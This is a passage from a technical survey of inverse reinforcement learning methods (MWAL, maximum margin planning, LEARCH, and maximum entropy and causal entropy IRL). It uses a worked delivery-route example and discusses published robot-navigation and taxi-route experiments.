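Units can do only limited damage, however. In this example, the share of B stays between one third and two thirds whatever the units, because outside that range the learner would do worse than the demonstrator on one of the features. When the true weights are non-negative, MWAL's exact solution is never worse than the demonstrator. Mixing features can remove this guarantee. If the designer records parcels and parcels minus minutes, the true reward has weights (2, −1), which the adversary cannot choose because it may not use negative weights. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the direction is uncertain. The set of allowed rewards is then wide enough to include the true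 one, but MWAL goes back to imitating the demonstrator, and it measures closeness by the largest gap in any single feature, in the designer's units.

A small gap in one feature can cause a large loss of reward if that feature's weight is large enough. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compares MWAL with policy matching and a maximum-likelihood method on a simulated sailing problem. Five of the six true weights were between −1 and −4, and the weight for sailing into the wind was −100,000. MWAL chose the same action as the demonstrator in about 84% of states but earned −15,440, against the demonstrator's −11.76. A gap of roughly 0.15 in the expected total of the sailing-into-the-wind feature would be enough to produce the whole loss. Policy matching agreed with the demonstrator in about 91% of states and still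 earned only −1,630, while the maximum-likelihood method agreed in 94% and matched the demonstrator's reward.

Ratia and colleagues did not rescale the features, and MWAL's result varied a great deal with how they approximated its feature expectations (with one approximation it earned −395), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of units. It does show that a method that compares action probabilities can lose a lot of reward on a feature with an enormous weight, because a few wrong actions barely change the comparison.

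## Maximum margin planning: when no weights make the demonstrations best

Maximum margin planning (MMP) compares the scores of whole plans, whereas the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire compare feature totals. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) for mobile robots that plan routes over open ground. They trained on several maps with different start and goal points so that the robot could use the learned reward on new maps. They did not assume that the demonstrator was maximising any reward. They treated the reward as a tool for reproducing behaviour, so odd-looking weights are a problem only if they lead to bad plans.

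### The quadratic program

Write yᵢ for the i-th of n demonstrations, y for any plan available on the same map, and f(y) for that plan's feature totals. In its simplest form, MMP solves

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [w·f(y) + L(y, yᵢ)], for every i

L(y, yᵢ) is the loss, which grows as plan y strays further from demonstration yᵢ. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that the plan visits but the demonstrator did not. The constraint requires the demonstration to outscore each alternative by at least that alternative's loss. A path that strays by one cell may therefore score almost as well as the demonstration, while a path through a different valley must score much worse. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which demonstration i falls short of its required margin, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes large weights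 relative to slack.

Without a penalty on the size of the weights, any positive lead could be scaled up to meet the required margin. If route B leads by 0.01, multiplying all the weights by 100 makes the lead 1 without changing any choice. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell therefore look for the smallest weights that achieve the required leads.

The loss rules out the zero reward, which fits any behaviour in the basic version of IRL. With w = 0 every plan scores 0, so the demonstration cannot beat the alternatives by the required margin. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) introduces the margin for this reason. But slack allows the zero reward again, with a penalty for each demonstration equal to the largest loss of any alternative. Whether zero weights then minimise the objective depends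 on the data.

A large map has far too many alternatives to check one by one, but only the one with the highest score plus loss matters. The learner finds it by adding the loss to the reward and running an ordinary planner. If y* is the resulting plan, the update for one demonstration is

w ← w − α[λw + f(y*) − f(yᵢ)]

where α is the step size. A feature gains weight if the demonstration has more of it than y*, and loses weight if it has less. This is the subgradient method, a form of gradient descent for convex functions with kinks. The added loss gives the alternatives a head start during training, so a demonstration that wins anyway should win comfortably once the head start is gone.

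On the delivery routes, suppose the demonstrator takes B once, the loss of A and C is 1 each, and λ is small enough that slack isn't worth using. The constraints are

4w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 (B over A) and 3w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 (B over C)

The smallest weights that satisfy both are (4/15, −1/15), which give the three routes scores of 0, 1 and 0. The true weights (1, 1) fail however they are scaled, because they make B and C tie. Because MMP requires a margin, it turns the tie into a strict preference and gives saved battery a slightly negative weight.

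### A penalty in the designer's units

If the designer multiplies a feature by s, a weight w on the rescaled feature has the same effect as a weight v = sw on the original. The penalty for an effective weight v is therefore w² = v²/s², so making a feature's numbers ten times as large cuts the penalty for the same influence to a hundredth. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell acknowledge that linear MMP had this sensitivity to scale and call it common among margin-based methods.

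The penalty matters only where the constraints leave it room. In the example above, two constraints fix two weights, so the designer gets the same effective reward in minutes, half-minutes or seconds. (It starts to change only when the unit is longer than two minutes.) But suppose route C was closed on the day of the demonstration. The only constraint left is that B must lead A by 1, and the program becomes

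minimise v₁² + v₂²/s² subject to 4v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1, which gives v = (4, s²)/(16 + s²)

The table shows what happens when C reopens and the robot uses the learned reward to choose among all three routes.

| Battery unit | s | Weight per parcel | Weight per minute | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | ½ | 0.246 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Minute | 1 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 1 | 0.47 |
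| Half-minute | 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quarter-minute | 4 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 1 | 2.13 |

The robot takes B in the first two rows and C in the last. The battery's share of the reward grows with the square of its scale, as it does in the first step of the projection method. Mixing features has a milder effect here. When the features are parcels and the sum of parcels and minutes, the effective weights change from (0.235, 0.059) to (0.220, 0.122), and the robot still takes B.

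The demonstrator never had to choose between B and C, so MMP's lack of information about how they compare is not a flaw in the method. MMP settles the comparison by favouring small weights, which makes the result depend on the designer's units. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich suggest using real knowledge instead, for example by penalising distance from a prior guess at the weights rather than from zero, or by requiring one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another. The first option still measures distance in the designer's units.

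### LEARCH

A weighted sum is often too simple for terrain. *Learning to Search* describes the design of good features for a linear cost as one of the hardest and slowest parts of building a robotic system. Ratliff and colleagues had already extended MMP by adding new features during training, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006). LEARCH is a simpler successor that learns a nonlinear cost, where a cost is just a negative reward. It repeats four steps:

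1. Compute the cost of every state from its features, and subtract the loss.
2. Plan the cheapest path.
3. Label the feature vectors along the planned path +1 (raise the cost) and those along the demonstrated path −1 (lower it).
4. Fit a regression model to these labels, add a small multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost, and go back to step 1.

Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps every cost positive, which planners such as A* require, and lets costs vary over a much wider range. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues used only blurred copies of a grey satellite image as features. Linear MMP found a cost that hardly varied, and its plans were close to the shortest path. LEARCH, using the exponential of a weighted sum of the same features as its cost, reproduced the expert's behaviour on new terrain after six iterations. This version of LEARCH can express costs outside the span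 of the original features, so it can sometimes make up for a missing feature that is a nonlinear function of the recorded ones.

It also removes the problem with units. When the regression model in step 4 is linear, each update to the weights is proportional to C⁻¹g. Here g is the difference in feature totals between the two paths, and C adds up the product of each visited feature vector with its own transpose. If the designer replaces φ with Mφ, g becomes Mg and C becomes MCMᵀ, and the effective update is

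Mᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹Mg = C⁻¹g

This is the same as before. Nothing else in the algorithm depends on the units, because it limits complexity by stopping early rather than by explicitly penalizing the weights. The result holds for mixed features as well as rescaled ones, provided that C is invertible. The protection varies with other regression models. For example, a regression tree splits on one feature at a time, so changing the units doesn't change where it splits the data, but mixing the features does.

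So Arora and Doshi seem to be wrong about scaling, at least for this version of LEARCH, when they list it among the methods highly sensitive to the choice of features. A method can therefore be protected from a change of units without comparing probability distributions.

LEARCH worked well in the field. On a test site of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not helped design the cost maps drew validation paths. The average loss on these was 0.551 with a learned cost map and 0.675 with one that engineers had tuned by hand. The more flexible regression models tended to overfit, and a mostly linear cost with a few regression trees gave the best results. But no regression model can assign different costs to two places with the same feature vector, and this limit matters when demonstrations disagree.

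### Demonstrations that cannot all win

Suppose the demonstrator alternates between B and C. Each trip along B requires B to score at least 1 more than C, and each trip along C requires the reverse. Adding the two constraints gives 0 ≥ 2, so no weights satisfy both, whatever the units. Each pair of trips therefore needs a total slack of at least 2. The zero reward needs exactly 2, 1 for each trip, and has the smallest possible weights, so MMP returns it even though the demonstrator never made a mistake. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour and allowed ties could identify the true weights up to scale from the same record, as the earlier wedge argument showed.

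The full record, in which 20% of trips follow A, also gives zero. Raising the scores of B and C by the same amount adds that amount to the slack of every trip along A, without resolving the conflict between B and C.

The result is different when the trips are split unevenly. If 60% follow B and 40% follow C, each small increase in B's lead reduces slack on six of every ten trips and increases it on the other four. MMP therefore gives B its full lead of 1. With a light penalty on the weights, it returns (4/15, −1/15), the same weights as for a demonstrator who always takes B.

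A missing feature can create this conflict even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. Suppose the demonstrator also dislikes crowds and would give up 2 points of reward to avoid one. On weekdays a school crowds route C, so B is worth 5 and C is worth 3. On Saturdays a market crowds route B, and the values are reversed. The demonstrator takes the better route each time, B on weekdays and C on Saturdays. With a count of crowds as a third feature, the weights (1, 1, −2) give the chosen route a lead of 2 every day, and no slack is needed. If the designer records only parcels and minutes, the routes look identical on both days and the demonstrations contradict each other. More data would change only the ratio of weekdays to Saturdays. Silver and colleagues list an incomplete description of the environment among the causes of inconsistent examples, along with human inconsistency and differences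 between experts. The learner can't distinguish these causes using only the recorded features.

### The detour through the grass

Silver and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while training Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. A person drew example paths on an overhead image. One path went very far around some obstacles, although the grass around them had essentially the same features everywhere. No cost function of those features can give this path the lowest cost, because a path closer to the obstacles crosses less of the same grass.

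Suppose the detour crosses 12 cells of grass, the direct path crosses 10, and each cell costs c. The detour then costs 2c more than the direct path, and the only way to shrink this gap is to lower c. Each update pulls the cost of grass towards zero by an amount that depends on the difference in length, not on the current cost. The planner does not allow a cost of zero, so the updates keep lowering it indefinitely.

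The detour also affects other demonstrations, because the same cost function applies to all grass. Suppose another demonstrator follows 15 cells of road to avoid crossing 10 cells of grass. This choice makes sense only if grass costs more than 1.5 times as much per cell as road. If fitting the detour lowers the cost of grass below that level, the robot will drive across the grass and fail to reproduce the second demonstration as well. This happened in the Crusher example, where the unexplained path kept the learner from reproducing another path that it could have reproduced if trained on that path alone.

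Throwing out such examples would be costly, because people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary, and Silver and colleagues wanted to keep what those paths could still teach. They changed the update instead, with a correction from *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008). Let U* and Uₑ count how often the planned path and the example path visit each feature vector. The ordinary update follows U* − Uₑ, and the corrected one follows

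U*/|U*| − Uₑ/|Uₑ|

where the bars stand for the total number of visits. On uniform grass this is 10/10 − 12/12 = 0, so the detour no longer pulls the cost down. Where the two paths cross clearly different terrain, the two updates are similar. Both articles include a proof that the corrected direction still has a positive inner product with the ordinary one unless the two sets of counts are proportional, so it usually still points downhill on the original objective. (The LEARCH article divides by Euclidean length instead, which Ratliff and colleagues found gave similar results.)

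With the correction, grass cost about 12% more in this example, and the learner reproduced the path that the detour had blocked. The correction also lowered the validation loss on a larger set of paths. It is only a partial remedy, because the robot still cuts close to the obstacles. If the person had a good reason to keep well away from them, such as soft ground that the image did not show, the learned cost still does not reflect it.

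For smaller errors, Silver and colleagues required only that the best path lie somewhere in a corridor around the example. In one case, two examples passed slightly too close to some trees, and allowing a corridor roughly tripled the learned cost of trees. The corridor also makes the objective non-convex, so training can settle on a poor local solution, though they found that this was not a problem in practice with more than a few examples.

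### How far the noise criticism holds

In an extended abstract of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues argue that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single policy is much better than all the others, which they say can happen often when there is noise. They claim their own method is more robust, and the full paper compares the two on taxi routes. One of these critics, Bagnell, also helped invent MMP.

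The delivery routes support them. B and C are equally good, and MMP returns the zero reward when a demonstrator uses both. But this result depends on the loss treating every wrong route as equally wrong. Suppose the designer sets the loss between B and C to ½ and keeps the loss between A and either of them at 1. With a light penalty on the weights, MMP then returns the weights (0.1, 0.1) from the full record, mistakes included. These weights give B and C a score of 0.5 and A a score of 0, which matches the true reward up to scale. Any loss between B and C that is above 0 and below 1 gives weights in the same proportions. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich likewise got somewhat better results in practice when they smoothed the loss so that paths near the demonstration counted as nearly right.

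Slack and a well-chosen loss can therefore absorb a fair amount of noise, but the designer has to know which plans are close substitutes before the learner has inferred anything about the reward. On a map, distance is a reasonable guide when the noise consists of small deviations from one good path, but a poor one when two good routes go through different valleys, which is the case the criticism addresses.

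Whatever the loss, the learner can't predict how often the demonstrator takes each route. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich squared the slack in their experiments, which makes the weights partly reflect the proportions. With a loss of 1 between B and C and a light penalty on the weights, B's lead is about 0.2 when 60% of the trips follow B, and about 0.98 when 99% do. But MMP has no rule for turning a lead into a probability, and it plans B every time in both cases.

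This may be an advantage for a robot that needs one good route. In the LEARCH article, Ratliff and colleagues contrast their single deterministic policy with the random mixtures that Abbeel and Ng's algorithms produce, whose behaviour can vary wildly. Someone who wants to predict a person's next trip, or to judge how strongly that person prefers B, also needs the probabilities.

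## Maximum entropy: fitting a distribution over trajectories or policies

Feature matching already gives each route a kind of frequency, which is its share of the mix that matches the demonstrator. With three routes and two features, only one mix matches. Most problems have many, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms stop at the first one they reach. Suppose the depot also has a route D, which delivers two parcels and saves two minutes of battery. Always taking D matches the demonstrator's averages of (2, 2), as do the old mix of 20% A, 40% B and 40% C and any blend of the two.

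In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues make this choice using a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to select the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the data. The entropy of a distribution p is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The selected distribution therefore favours particular trajectories no more than fitting the data requires.

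### From matching to an exponential formula

Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and μₑ for the demonstrator's averages. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = μₑ and Σ p(τ) = 1

The sums run over every trajectory the agent could have taken, including those the demonstrator never took. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) write the program this way in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their survey, Arora and Doshi sum over only the demonstrated trajectories, which looks like a slip.

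The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here one wᵢ for each feature and one η for the total probability, and adds the constraints to the objective:

−Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − μₑ) + η(Σ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + η = 0

Solving for p(τ) and choosing η so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

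p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

The multipliers act as reward weights, so w·f(τ) serves as the reward of trajectory τ, even though the derivation did not assume a reward. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.72) times as probable.

With four routes, the weights that satisfy the constraints are about (0.139, 0.139), and the probabilities are 14.8% for A, 29.7% each for B and C, and 25.8% for D. The model gives D this probability even though the record contains no trips along it, because the calculation uses only the record's averages, which are compatible with taking D often. A designer who wants the model to account for the absence of D has to add a feature that captures it.

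The program above returns a distribution over trajectories and one weight vector. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* instead describes maximum entropy IRL as finding a distribution over reward functions, and Arora and Doshi describe it similarly. Bayesian IRL, a different family of methods, does return a distribution over rewards.

### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

The derivation gives the form of the answer but not the values of w. To find them, the learner can treat the exponential formula as a statistical model and choose the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-likelihood of the recorded trajectories is

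ℓ(w) = w·μₑ − ln Z(w)

and its gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = μₑ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

This is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the model. If the demonstrator delivers more parcels than the model predicts, the weight on parcels goes up. At the maximum the difference is zero, so the features match, and fitting by maximum likelihood also solves the entropy problem. Because ℓ is concave, gradient steps can't get stuck on a lower peak.

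On the original three routes, start with w = (0, 0). Every route then has probability 1/3, the expected totals are (1.67, 1.67), and the gradient is (0.33, 0.33). With a step size of 0.3, both weights move to 0.100, then 0.125, then 0.133. The exact solution is easy to find by hand. B and C must each be twice as probable as A, so

4w₁ + w₂ = ln 2 and w₁ + 4w₂ = ln 2

which gives w₁ = w₂ = (ln 2)/5 ≈ 0.139. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, as in the record. (With only three routes, matching alone fixes these probabilities. The exponential formula then supplies the weights.)

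The learner's distribution matches the demonstrator's expected features, so both have the same value under every reward that is linear in those features. Abbeel and Ng gave this guarantee for an exact match.

### Graded preferences instead of a winner

Maximum margin planning returned zero weights for this record because trips along B and trips along C imposed contradictory constraints. They don't conflict under the exponential model, where a trip along C is evidence that C has a fairly high reward, but not necessarily a higher one than B. Trips along A don't contradict the model either, since it gives every route some probability. They only move the weights towards zero. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for using such models on people, who often behave suboptimally.

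The maximum entropy weights also change gradually as the recorded trips change. If the demonstrator took A on 20% of trips, B on 48% and C on 32%, the weights would be about (0.202, 0.067), and the model would reproduce all three shares. Maximum margin planning, with a loss of 1 for every wrong route and a light penalty on the weights, again returns zero weights.

The size of the weights is now informative, unlike when only the ranking of routes mattered. If A's share fell from 20% to 2%, with the rest split evenly between B and C, each weight would rise from 0.139 to about 0.64. The demonstrator would still value parcels relative to minutes as before, but would choose good routes over bad ones more consistently. Small weights may therefore mean that the demonstrator cares little about the features or makes many mistakes, and we can't tell which from the record. If the demonstrator never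 took A, the weights would grow without limit, because each increase brings A's predicted share closer to its recorded share of zero.

Whoever uses the model must still decide how the robot should act. If the robot samples its route from the fitted distribution, it also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes and earns 4.0 on average. If it takes the route with the highest learned reward, it earns 5.

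### The worst-case guarantee

An exact result supports choosing the least committed distribution, and Gleave and Toyer state it as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities for the trajectories. An adversary then picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data, which here means those whose feature averages equal the demonstrator's. The forecaster's loss is the log loss, −ln of the probability announced for the trajectory that occurs. Announcing the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the largest expected loss that the adversary can cause.

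The proof is short. Let p* be the maximum-entropy distribution with weights w. If the truth is q, the forecaster who announces p* expects to lose

−Σ q(τ) ln p*(τ) = ln Z(w) − w·Σ q(τ) f(τ) = ln Z(w) − w·μₑ

Every permitted q has the same feature averages, so this loss equals the entropy of p* whichever q the adversary chooses. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, the adversary can choose q = p*, and the expected loss is then higher, because announcing anything other than the true distribution raises the expected log loss.

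In the four-route example, every permitted true distribution over routes is a blend of the old mix and always taking D, so checking those two extremes is enough.

| Announced probabilities (A, B, C, D) | Loss if the truth is the old mix | Loss if the truth is always D | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy (0.148, 0.297, 0.297, 0.258) | 1.354 | 1.354 | 1.354 |
| Uniform (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
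| Half old mix, half D (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5) | 1.748 | 0.693 | 1.748 |
| Old mix (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0) | 1.055 | infinite | infinite |

The maximum-entropy forecast has the best worst-case performance, but someone who knew that the demonstrator never takes D would do better with the old mix. The maximum-entropy forecast is also only slightly better than a uniform guess here, because two averages give little information about four routes.

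The guarantee is relative to the features, because they determine which distributions the adversary may choose as the truth, and the adversary can change anything they don't measure. If the designer also recorded whether each trip used D, only the old mix would match, and the guaranteed loss would fall to 1.055. If the designer dropped the second feature, the minutes of battery saved, and recorded only the parcels, more distributions would match, and the guaranteed loss would stay the same or rise. The result therefore shows how to make the best of a given feature set in one particular sense, but it is not evidence that a different feature set would have led to a similar answer.

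The guarantee also assumes that μₑ is the demonstrator's true average, but a learner with few trips has only an estimate. The guarantee concerns prediction, and maximising entropy does not strengthen the separate guarantee about value, which comes from feature matching alone.

### Computing the expected totals

Each gradient step requires the expected feature totals under the model. With three routes this is a short sum, but an agent with four actions at each of 50 steps has about 10³⁰ action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues can avoid listing them because the reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. In a problem that ends after T steps, with one starting state and actions whose outcomes are certain, two passes are enough to compute the expected totals.

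The backward pass starts at the end and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state:

1. Set Z_T(s) = 1 for every state s in which a trajectory may end, and 0 for the others.
2. For t = T − 1 down to 0, compute Z_t(s, a) = exp(w·φ(s, a)) · Z_{t+1}(s′) for each action, where s′ is the state that the action leads to.
3. Add these up over the actions to get Z_t(s).
4. Set the probability of each action to π_t(a | s) = Z_t(s, a) / Z_t(s).

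The forward pass uses these probabilities to work out how often the agent visits each state:

1. Set D₀(s) = 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others.
2. For t = 0 up to T − 1, compute D_{t+1}(s′) by adding up D_t(s) · π_t(a | s) over all the states and actions that lead to s′.
3. Add up D_t(s) · π_t(a | s) · φ(s, a) over all times, states and actions. The result is the vector of expected feature totals.

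Each pass handles every state and action once per time step, so the computation grows linearly with T even though the number of trajectories grows exponentially.

The delivery routes fit this scheme if the robot first chooses between A and a road to a junction, then chooses between B and C at the junction. Suppose all the reward of B and C comes after the junction. With weights of 0.139, each of them has an exponentiated reward of 2, so Z is 2 + 2 = 4 at the junction and 1 + 4 = 5 at the depot. The robot therefore takes A with probability 1/5 and heads for the junction with probability 4/5, where it is equally likely to choose B or C. The forward pass gives probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.4 each for B and C.

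Two other probabilistic methods, policy matching and an early form of Bayesian IRL, make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value under the best subsequent behaviour. Heading for the junction then counts as 2 instead of 4, because only the better of the two continuations matters. With the same weights, each route has a probability of 1/3, so A is as likely as B although A has a lower reward. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences. Probability is divided separately at each fork, so routes in heavily branching areas lose probability. In their example, three paths have equal rewards and two of them share their first stretch. The action-based model gives 50% to the separate path and 25% to each of the others.

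The action-based model can fit the delivery record despite label bias, but its weights must be doubled to 0.277, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In a road network with many forks, a single rescaling may not correct every junction.

Unlike the passes above, the procedure that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 also covers random outcomes, and it uses one set of action probabilities at every time step to approximate a very long horizon. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published procedure only approximates the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them in correspondence. At each transition, their exact method combines the total weight of all the ways to arrive there with the total weight of all the ways to continue.

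It also handles demonstrations of different lengths. The direct version takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length. Padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state that has no reward reduces this to linear time. In the paper's experiments, the exact method recovered rewards better than the approximate ones, though according to the paper, approximations often generalise well enough.

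### When outcomes are random

So far the agent's actions have determined its trajectory. When chance also plays a part, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential by the probabilities of the transitions:

p(τ) ≈ q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

Here q(τ) is the product of the transition probabilities along τ. They justified this as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* lists the restriction to deterministic environments as one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks.

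Snoswell and colleagues later showed that the formula is the exact solution if one minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q instead of maximising entropy, subject to the same feature matching. This divergence measures how far a distribution departs from the natural dynamics. The derivation is rigorous, but it doesn't make the formula a good description of an agent, because the solution can change the odds of chance events as well as the agent's choices, and no real agent can change those odds.

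Suppose a robot can take a safe road worth 2, or a bridge that is worth 4 when open and −10 when closed. The bridge is open half the time, so it is worth −3 on average, and the robot can't find out in advance whether it is open. The formula gives the safe road a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and the bridge a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 27.3. It therefore predicts that the robot takes the bridge 79% of the time and almost always finds it open.

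Gleave and Toyer discuss a similar case from Ziebart's thesis, in which a shortcut has a 50% chance of reaching a goal with a reward of 1 and otherwise gives a reward of −100. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the trajectory formula favours the shortcut even though the safe path is always better on average.

The problem also affects the weights. A learner that fits this formula can match the demonstrator's feature totals in its model by assuming better luck than the demonstrator had. If the robot then follows the fitted action probabilities in the real world, its totals may not match the demonstrator's.

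Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Each term of the causal entropy depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising ordinary entropy favours actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain.

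Maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching leads to the soft Bellman equations:

Qₜ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = ln Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is the value of being in that state. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define the best possible policy, use a maximum over actions. The maximum entropy equations replace it with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest and exceeds it by more when several are about equally good.

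The value of an action with random outcomes includes the term ln E[exp V(s′)] under the trajectory formula, but E[V(s′)] under causal entropy. The first expression is never smaller than the second, and a small chance of a very good outcome can dominate it. For the bridge, the first is about 3.3 and the second is −3. The causal model therefore gives the bridge a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. When outcomes are certain, both expressions reduce to V(s′), and with no discounting V is the logarithm of Z from the backward pass.

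To fit the weights w, the learner repeats three steps. It solves the soft Bellman equations for the current w, computes the feature totals of the resulting policy, and moves w in the direction of the demonstrations' feature totals minus the policy's. Gleave and Toyer prove that this is again maximum likelihood if the transitions in the demonstrations follow the true dynamics. A small set of demonstrations meets this condition only roughly, since the demonstrator may by chance have found bridges open unusually often.

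### A distribution over policies

Boularias, Krömer and Peters (2012), in *Structured Apprenticeship Learning*, move the distribution up a level. They assign a probability to every deterministic policy, meaning every complete rule that names one action for each state, and maximise the entropy of that distribution subject to feature matching. The derivation runs as before, with the expected totals μ(π) of a policy in place of the totals of a trajectory:

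P(π) ∝ exp(w·μ(π))

One advantage is that random outcomes need no special treatment, because μ(π) already averages over them. The policy "take the bridge" therefore has a reward of −3 and a probability of 0.7%, as in the causal version.

Arora and Doshi stress a different advantage of fitting a distribution over policies, which is that the number of policies is fixed, while the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. They think this growth makes the trajectory version intractable for long demonstrations. That understates what the trajectory version can handle, because the two passes never list the trajectories. The number of policies can also be enormous. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| policies. The 10-by-25 grid in which Boularias and colleagues tested their method has four actions and 250 states, so it has about 10¹⁵⁰ policies.

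Computing the normalising constant directly requires the value of each of these policies. Boularias and colleagues suggest reusing the values of similar policies, splitting the states into groups with few connections between them, or restricting the set of policies. In the grid experiment, they considered only the 751 policies that differ from the demonstration in at most one state.

Fitting a distribution over policies instead of trajectories also changes what the learner counts. In the delivery tree, a deterministic policy specifies a choice at both the depot and the junction, even if the robot never reaches the junction. Two of the four policies therefore produce route A. With weights of 0.139, each route gets a probability of 1/3. To match the record, the weights have to rise to 0.277. The two versions give the same route probabilities here because only one set of probabilities matches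 the features. If a route like D were available, they could match the same features and predict different behaviour. Maximum entropy therefore gives a unique answer only once the designer has decided what the distribution is over.

Boularias and colleagues mainly wanted to cope with noisy features. They added a second kind of constraint, on how often neighbouring states have the same action, so that the learner also imitates the demonstrator's habit of going straight. In their grid the true reward was 1 at the goal and −20 in bad regions. The policy version learned weights of 1.2 and −20.7 in 4 seconds without the neighbour constraint, and 1.2 and −18.0 in 173 seconds with it.

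In the test grids, randomly chosen states had false readings of up to 0.2 on the bad-region feature, enough to make a harmless square look up to 4 points worse. The plain version did slightly better when few states were noisy, but the version with the neighbour constraint did better when more were. Both versions used a distribution over policies, so the improvement came from the knowledge about the task that the constraint added.

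### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the trajectory version on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, they collected GPS traces from 25 drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They matched the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections. They discarded roughly 30% of the approximately 13,000 trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

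The map is deterministic, so the simple formula applies. Each destination defines a slightly different problem, but they all share the same weights. The 22 features are a path's miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and its numbers of straight crossings, left turns, right turns, hard left turns and hard right turns. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues normalised the probabilities over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all possible ones.

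"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its method with maximum margin planning, the action-based model, and a planner that picks the fastest route based on road speeds. Each method predicted the path of a test trip from its origin and destination. For the action-based model, the paper tests both the most likely path and the path with the lowest learned cost.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log probability |
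|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. Maximum entropy matched 3.5 percentage points more of the distance than maximum margin planning and about one point more than the better action-based variant. The gap to maximum margin planning is notable because the first two measures score a single best path, which is what that method produces. The gap fits the criticism that the method performs poorly when several routes are about equally good. However, Ziebart and colleagues do not say which loss function they used for it, and on the delivery routes, whether it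 learned anything depended on the loss.

The log probabilities mean that a typical demonstrated path had a probability of about 1 in 940 under maximum entropy and 1 in 2,700 under the action-based model. Part of this difference may come from the restricted class of paths, since a model that spreads its probability over fewer paths can give each one more. The article is inconsistent about whether the demonstrated paths came from the training set or the test set.

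The probabilities also allow predictions that a single best path can't. Given the first part of a trip, the model can compare possible destinations by combining how well the partial route suits each one with how often drivers go there. In one test, Ziebart and colleagues used this to predict which of five destinations around the city a driver was heading for.

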